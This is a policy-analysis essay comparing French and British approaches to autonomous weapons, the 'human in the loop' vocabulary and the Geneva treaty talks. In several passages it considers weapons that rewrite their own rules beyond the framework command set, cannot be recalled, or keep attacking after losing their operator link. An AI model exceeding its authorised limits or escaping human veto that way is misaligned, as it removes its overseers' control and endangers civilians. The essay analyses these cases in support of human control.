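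This answer creates a different problem, because the committee also allows PALWS to carry machine-learning software "capable of changing their own or another PALWS' rules during a mission". The difference between a PALWS and a LAWS is then whether the new rules take it outside its framework. That test is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on the framework, and the committee sets no limit on how broad a framework may be. A commander who authorised attacks on any armoured vehicle in a province for a week would satisfy the wording of G6, though perhaps not IHL.

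The committee does prefer to keep learning for periods when the weapon is not in use. G9 itself asks only for clear conditions.

The test also assumes that a weapon will stay within its framework. The naval researcher Jean-François Pelliard, in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes*, doubts that anyone can completely trust an AI system to do so. He writes that a sensor trained to spot threats around the port of Toulon would be poorly suited to Abu Dhabi, where the coast and the boats look different. He proposes three ways to control a mission: setting its limits, having grounds for confidence in the system, and keeping a veto. He wants at least two for each mission, but concedes that nobody can guarantee any of them. A veto, for example, needs a working communications link, which jamming or deep water can cut.

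Just after its definitions, the committee concedes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which a weapon that overrode its specifications would bring an operational advantage and command might find this acceptable. Taken alone, this concession would let a French commander accept what the committee rejects.

Two other passages reduce this risk. G7 requires command to explicitly validate a new framework, so a weapon could exceed its original limits only after a person had replaced them. Principle P5 adds that the distinction "cannot hinge solely on proper human use" and must also rest on technical and organisational safeguards. The committee seems to have reasoned that commanders under pressure will be tempted to relax the limits, and that the weapon's design should not rely entirely on their restraint.

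This reading is the most sensible one, but some difficulties remain. P5 allows either kind of safeguard, although an armed force can suspend its own procedures in a crisis more easily than it can alter locked software. The French text also describes PALWS as acceptable because their autonomy is limited *or* because command controls their use, where the English has "and". With "or", command control alone might be enough, which is hard to reconcile with P5.

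The parliamentary definition that de Ganay and Gouttefarde adopted in July 2020 would put the line elsewhere. Under it, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can choose and engage a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. A partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) could meet that definition if command had assigned it both identification and engagement.

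But the two deputies also used a narrower test, based on a scale from the researcher Thierry Berthier. They thought the scale, which runs from L0 to L5, was more precise than the loop terms. At L0, a person operates the weapon entirely by remote control. At L3, the weapon proposes a target and a person authorises the shot. At L4, the weapon decides to fire, but a supervisor can deactivate it. At L5, it has no human oversight, and nobody can regain control except by destroying it. The deputies counted only L5 weapons as LAWS.

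By that test, a PALWS with an off switch is at L4 and is not a LAWS, but one that nobody can recall is at L5 and is a LAWS, even if it never leaves the framework its commander set. The committee would accept a weapon that nobody can recall if other safeguards were good enough.

### A committee member's defence

The deputies had taken their broad definition from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then head of the armed forces ministry's strategic research institute, who presented it as internationally accepted. He also sat on the ethics committee, which chose a narrower definition nine months later. Jeangène Vilmer (2021) defended that choice in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that limiting LAWS to fully autonomous weapons prevents confusion with remotely operated or supervised weapons, and that some states had used the difficulty of defining LAWS to obstruct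 the talks.

He himself raised the obvious objection that France may be rejecting weapons nobody ever wanted, and so making the ones armies do want look legitimate. He called this a valid concern but replied that the committee had meant only to add rigour. He argued that people tend to treat autonomy as all or nothing, whereas armed forces will add it gradually. In his view, the new category directs attention to the weapons that matter, including existing loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop. Whether those weapons are acceptable, he said, depends on the conditions.

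This is a good defence of having a separate category for partially autonomous weapons. It is a weaker defence of the committee's rejection of fully autonomous ones, because Jeangène Vilmer agrees that nobody wants full autonomy, which would make weapons unpredictable and so "militarily useless". Rejecting them therefore gives up little. He also responds to an objection about the effect by explaining what the committee intended. Finally, he makes one condition sound stricter than it is. He says a PALWS should not use what it learns during a mission to program new tasks without human involvement, but G9 leaves the conditions open.

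Opponents in parliament reject the distinction. In *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, the left-wing deputy Arnaud Le Gall argues that it is morally wrong to let a machine choose a target and decide to strike, and that only human understanding can weigh what is lawful and humane in a confrontation. On this view, a PALWS that selects a target and fires would be wrong however tight its framework. The committee would answer that the commander made the decision when setting the framework. That is convincing for a narrow framework but much less so for a broad one, where the commander may know little about who or what the weapon will hit.

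The legal commentary *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion* describes the committee's approach as in line with campaigners' calls for a ban, which misses the disagreement between them. The commentary also notes that the campaign group Article 36 wanted to ban all military systems capable of autonomous targeting and firing, which would include many PALWS.

### From the opinion to French policy

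France, which started the CCW debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, had a narrow definition before the committee did. In August 2019 it told the CCW that LAWS should mean systems able both to define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation and to use lethal force without any human control or oversight. The committee's definition is slightly broader, because it could include a weapon that rewrote its mission while an operator could still switch it off, which France's 2019 definition would exclude.

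The ministry first responded to the opinion by condemning any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the ministry described these as weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set, which is close to the committee's wording. The minister, Florence Parly, would comment on the rest of the opinion once her departments had studied it. The ministry also stated in its press release that a PALWS cannot deploy without human intervention and that humans remain "at the heart of decisions on the use of lethal force". The first claim matches the opinion, but the second overstates the human role, since command can assign engagement itself to the weapon.

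In 2022, France, Germany and other states proposed a two-tier approach based on this distinction, under which states would renounce fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. An earlier question from a deputy, published by the Assemblée nationale, had criticised France for offering only a non-binding political declaration while developing increasingly autonomous military programmes. By December 2024, however, the foreign ministry supported a legally binding protocol to the CCW, as it said in its reply to Le Gall. France had submitted proposals with Germany, Bulgaria, Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway.

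The same reply defines the first tier as LAWS operating outside *any* form of human control. The second covers lethal weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, which states would have to develop and use in conformity with IHL. As in 2019, the test is the absence of human control, and it no longer includes the weapon's ability to rewrite its own rules. A self-modifying weapon with an off switch might therefore fall under the regulated tier, although the committee wants France to refuse it.

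In March 2026 the armed forces ministry worded its position differently again. Answering the deputy Michèle Tabarot in *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*, it favoured banning fully autonomous systems "whose compatibility with international law could not be guaranteed" and regulating partially autonomous ones, for which it used the committee's acronym, SALIA. It is unclear whether the quoted phrase describes all fully autonomous systems or only some of them. The ministry cited both of the committee's opinions on the subject but did not say whether French forces must follow the twenty-five guidelines.

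The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, according to *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (Vie publique, 2026), a page on the French government's information site. *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the conference ended with an agreement only to prepare a text by 2028, and that the text's rules may be optional.

### The later opinion on military AI

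In 2021 the committee left out decision-support systems, which advise people but do not fire weapons. It reasoned that they are not lethal in themselves and that studying them alongside weapons would bring no benefit. This was a large omission because, as Pelliard points out, software that filters information and ranks options can shape a decision to kill even when a person gives the order.

The French Defence Ethics Committee's broader opinion of January 2025 kept the principle that humans are responsible in all circumstances. It extended the full legal review, which the committee had recommended for lethal weapons with decision-making autonomy, to any AI in a system that the armed forces use. The opinion did not use the terms LAWS or PALWS, and it warned against confusing military AI with autonomous weapons, which are a much smaller subject.

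In the committee's examples, a system's advice can come close to the use of force. One system monitors six camera feeds for the crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. The committee's list of possible uses also includes "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making".

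The 2025 opinion relies mostly on context rather than on a line between kinds of weapon. Under it, command should base how much it delegates to an AI system on its assessment of the situation, including whether the environment is hostile, and should be able to raise or lower the level of automation where appropriate. This is closer to the British idea of context-appropriate involvement than anything in the 2021 opinion.

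The committee also says that operators and commanders must remain free to decide differently from the system, based on their own experience or intuition, and that their superiors must treat such doubts as legitimate. A commander who has doubts should check "whenever possible". This is a sound protection against rubber-stamping when there is time to check, but an overloaded commander is the least able to question the system. For decisions under heavy pressure, the committee asks that the system be robust enough to offer such a commander reliable "instinctive solutions".

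## How each ministry treats loop terms, tested on particular weapons

Neither the British policy nor the French opinion classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy does not use these terms at all. It accepts either live supervision or limits set beforehand, so a weapon in any of the three categories could comply. The loop term alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a British weapon complies.

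The French Defence Ethics Committee mentions humans "in the loop" once, in paragraph 84 of its 2021 opinion, in a list of reasons people might object to partially autonomous weapons (PALWS). Local people, the French public or soldiers themselves might feel watched by weapons, fear for their safety or worry about "the absence of humans in the loop". The committee treats this worry as a serious risk to public confidence but does not use it to judge whether a weapon is acceptable. In the committee's own description of human control, people supervise "high-level goals" rather than monitor each combat action, and have enough information to take over when necessary.

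The opinion also discusses a different idea, the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide and act), which describes how quickly a force reacts to events. The committee wants French forces to complete this cycle faster than their enemies. That goal can conflict with keeping a human in the loop, since waiting for a person to approve each shot slows the cycle.

### The French doctrine centre's scale

An appendix to the opinion reproduces a four-level scale from the CICDE, the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation. The centre does not use loop terms, but its levels roughly correspond to them:

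- **Remotely operated.** A crew does the work from a distance, as with the Reaper drone, although the aircraft may fly home by itself if communications fail. The human is in the loop.
- **Supervised.** The machine navigates, observes and aims. A person monitors it constantly and decides on the high-level tasks, which include designating targets and engaging weapons. Despite the name, this is closer to "in the loop" than to "on the loop".
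- **Semi-autonomous.** The machine carries out the high-level tasks too, within strict limits of space and time, and cannot change its programming, rules or mission without a human. Mobile systems have a link through which command can change or halt the mission. The human is on the loop while the link works and out of it when the link fails.
- **Fully autonomous.** The machine may act outside its initial programming, and nobody can control or deactivate it. The human is out of the loop.

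The top level is much narrower than "out of the loop". A Harpy drone with no link to its operators leaves them out of the loop, but it falls below the top level because it does not rewrite its programming. The appendix acknowledges that the Red Cross would call some of the centre's semi-autonomous systems autonomous, and suggests placing those without a communications link just below the top level. It adds that the difference matters for describing certain weapons already in service.

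"Semi-autonomous" is also easy to mistranslate. The Pentagon uses it to mean roughly that a human selects the targets, while the French centre includes weapons that designate and engage targets by themselves. An American and a French officer could therefore agree that a weapon was semi-autonomous but disagree about who decides to fire.

The committee's reasons for going beyond this scale are fairly clear, though it does not set them out in one place. It observes that the top level describes systems that "do not yet exist", so that label is little help to a minister deciding what to buy. The lower levels describe how machines behave but include little about commanders' duties. The definition of a PALWS adds those duties, along with safeguards against commanders neglecting them.

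A drone that learns by changing some of its own rules during a mission, but that its operators can still switch off, fits neither the semi-autonomous nor the fully autonomous category on the centre's scale. The committee could accept it as a PALWS if it stayed within its employment framework.

### Five weapons under three vocabularies

In the table, "stated" verdicts appear in the British policy or the French opinion, and "inferred" verdicts follow from applying the definitions. All the loop verdicts are inferred.

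| Case | Loop terms | UK requirement | French committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | On the loop | Acceptable with suitable limits (inferred) | PALWS (inferred) |
| Ship defence against hypersonic weapons | Out of the loop for the first shot | Acceptable without live supervision (stated) | PALWS (inferred) |
| Naval mine | Out of the loop | Probably outside the policy if it contains no AI (inferred) | Automated weapon, not a PALWS (stated) |
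| Attack drone that continues after losing its link | Moves to out of the loop | Depends on the limits set beforehand (inferred) | PALWS if it keeps to its framework (inferred) |
| Drone that assigns another drone a new mission | No verdict | No specific rule (inferred) | Allowed within the initial framework; beyond it, command must approve first (stated) |

The Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, is the most familiar of these weapons. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, lists it among the air defences that react faster than a human operator and says the UK operates it. Such systems have been in service for more than twenty years, in 89 countries by one estimate. Watts reports that the guns rotate between Royal Navy and Royal Fleet Auxiliary ships, and that British doctrine, since withdrawn, called the guns "automated".

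The French committee reserves "automated" for simpler devices. It describes the Phalanx as able to select and destroy targets without human intervention "within a pre-determined and limited framework", which is close to its definition of a PALWS. The committee discusses the gun under the risks of incidents involving PALWS, but never directly calls it one.

The committee is interested in who would be responsible if such a gun shot down a friendly aircraft. Investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that setting, whether they knew the error was possible, whether the deployment followed doctrine and whether the designers had documented the risk. These questions concern decisions people made before the gun fired, but the term "on the loop" draws attention to the sailor with the off switch, who may have had the least influence on the outcome.

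In the British example of defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, a sailor might still have an off switch, which would nominally put them on the loop. However, the missiles are so fast that the sailor could perhaps prevent the second shot but not the first. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that insisting on live supervision here could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint".

The French committee wants PALWS partly to counter the same missiles, and it cites ships' self-protection as one of their advantages. This is the clearest case where both texts accept a weapon with no human in the loop.

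A human can be out of the loop without any advanced technology. Once a naval mine is armed, nobody approves or vetoes the explosion. The British requirement applies to weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" and appears in a policy about AI, so it probably doesn't cover a mine that explodes on contact. It probably would cover a mine that used AI to compare a ship's sound with stored recordings.

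The French Defence Ethics Committee exempts the mine because its mechanism is so simple. A mine that could tell a warship from a ferry might therefore lose the exemption and face the committee's conditions for PALWS, even though it would be more discriminating.

The drone that loses its link is a harder case. Suppose jamming cuts the connection while the drone is attacking vehicles inside a ten-kilometre box under supervision, and it carries on with the human out of the loop. The French doctrine centre's rule requires a semi-autonomous system whose link breaks unintentionally to comply strictly with the last framework it received, which may require it to return or go on standby.

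Continuing to attack is therefore a breach only if command had not authorised unsupervised attacks. If the framework required a person to approve every shot and the drone dropped that condition when the link failed, it departed from its framework, which the committee says a PALWS should never be able to do. If command had authorised the drone from the start to keep attacking without the link, it is still a PALWS.

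The British policy contains no rule for when a weapon loses its link to its operator. Officials would have to judge whether the preset limits were adequate without supervision, and they should do so before launch because jamming is common in war. An operating area that is acceptable while an operator watches live video may be far too large once the video is lost.

The loop terms do not work for the last case because they describe whether a person can approve or stop an attack, but not who or what chose the mission. An officer could approve the second drone's strike, and so be in the loop, without knowing that another machine had sent the drone there.

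Under the committee's eighth guideline (G8), a reconnaissance drone may send an armed drone after a tank if the tank is within the area and target set that command has defined. If the tank is in the next valley, outside that area, an officer must first approve the new mission. The doctrine centre's scale is stricter because it bars a semi-autonomous system from changing its mission without human intervention.

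The British policy has nothing as specific. Its nearest equivalent is an ethical principle requiring clear responsibility for each element of an AI system, including systems assembled from many suppliers' parts. Under that principle, someone must be responsible for the software that reassigns the drones, but a person is not required to approve each reassignment.

### Where the tests part

The British ministry asks whether human involvement suits the weapon and its use, while the French committee first asks whether the weapon can operate outside the framework set by command. They can therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

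If a drone can rewrite its engagement rules beyond its framework, but an attentive operator watches it and can stop it, British officials could find that supervision sufficient. The French committee would probably reject the drone, because it sees the danger in the design, and a watchful operator does not remove that danger. A drone with fixed rules that hunts armoured vehicles across a whole city for a day, unsupervised, might satisfy the French guideline on frameworks, but British officials ought to object to the lack of supervision in such a crowded setting.

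The two ministries differ less in practice than these examples suggest. The French Defence Ethics Committee also expects command to define the degree of control "for each piece of equipment and each context", as command already does for existing weapons. French commanders would therefore judge each context much as British ones would, but with an additional rule about weapons that can exceed their limits.

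### Loop terms in current British debate

British ministers and officials still use the loop terms that the 2022 policy avoids. In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that forces must be able to take the human "out of the loop when required". In *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, Barrientos contrasted such remarks with the government's insistence that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

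The two positions are compatible if "fully autonomous" is used in its UK sense. The 2022 policy allows the human to be taken out of the loop only if people have set suitable limits beforehand. Carns's "when required" leaves open what would justify removing the human. The policy gives the example of a missile seconds from a ship. A shortage of drone operators would be a much weaker reason, particularly over land.

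Barrientos links the remarks to Ukraine's use of drones that hunt military targets without human confirmation. These drones are a harder test of the policy than ship defence, because civilians and soldiers may be close together and the scene can change while a drone is in flight.

The remarks may not represent the present leadership's view. Over the summer, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary in a few months. However, there is little sign that the new government is less enthusiastic about the technology. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that it had "doubled down" on its AI ambitions.

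A second example is the Digital Targeting Web, a British project to connect the forces' sensors, decision-makers and weapons. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a "targeting superstructure" spanning land, air and sea. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that ministry slides on the project contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception".

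The slogan is harder to reconcile with the 2022 policy than Carns's remark is. In that policy, the UK Ministry of Defence calls teams of humans and machines its "default approach to AI adoption". It also says that more autonomous systems are not necessarily more capable, and promises to consider the degree of autonomy and the type of human control case by case. The slogan reverses that default, so that officials have to justify human participation.

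Whether it also breaks the requirement on weapons depends on which tasks become autonomous. If the phrase refers to moving data between sensors and headquarters, it does not. If it refers to decisions to attack, the ministry would still have to show that people's involvement was appropriate for each weapon and use, and it could not do so by citing a general default. Even then, the weapons would not automatically be "fully autonomous" in the UK sense, because the ministry could argue that preset limits provided the involvement.

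The requirement is also hard to apply to the network because its wording covers *weapons* that identify, select and attack targets. In a targeting web, a satellite might find the target, software might select it and a missile might fly to the coordinates. Read narrowly, the requirement would not apply, because no single weapon in that chain performs all three functions. The ministry's ethical principles also cover decision support, and the ministry acknowledges in them that sorting and filtering information can complicate human control. The sensible reading is that the requirement applies to the whole chain, but the ministry has not written that into the sentence.

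A warning in the French committee's 2021 opinion closely fits the slogan. The committee wrote that humans must not be "a last resort" who take over when automated functions cannot determine what to do. People in that position, who intervene only by exception, may stop paying attention, trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their ability to handle a complex situation.

British campaigners doubt that the policy would restrain such a system. Drone Wars UK, quoted in Computer Weekly, called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group's director, Chris Cole, argued that faster targeting erodes oversight and will inevitably cause more civilian casualties. More casualties are not inevitable, since better identification could also prevent some mistakes, but he is right about oversight, because an officer with less time per target can check less.

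Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This matters for human involvement "by exception" because without such records the ministry would struggle to learn which decisions had needed a person. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* is more favourable to automation but also recommends balancing speed with legal and ethical safeguards.

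### The words on the table in Geneva

The governments negotiating in the GGE have also mostly avoided loop terms. None appears in the group's eleven guiding principles, parts of which resemble the British and French texts. The third principle makes the quality and extent of "human-machine interaction" depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, much as the British policy does. The fourth requires "a responsible chain of human command and control", which is closer to the French committee's concern with command. Under the ninth, these technologies should not be described in human terms, a point the French committee also makes.

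The group's later draft, a rolling text that its chair circulated in May 2025, is closer to the British wording. It used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UK also uses "context-appropriate", but pairs it with "involvement", which is less demanding than "control". The draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. Many PALWS would meet that description, as would the Phalanx in automatic mode. The draft has no counterpart to the French committee's test of whether a weapon can change its own rules.

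States went to the CCW Review Conference in November 2026 divided over what to do with the text. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, more than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia still objected after an all-night session, and the talks on a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

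The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The experts will continue drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). All 128 parties to the convention must agree on the wording.
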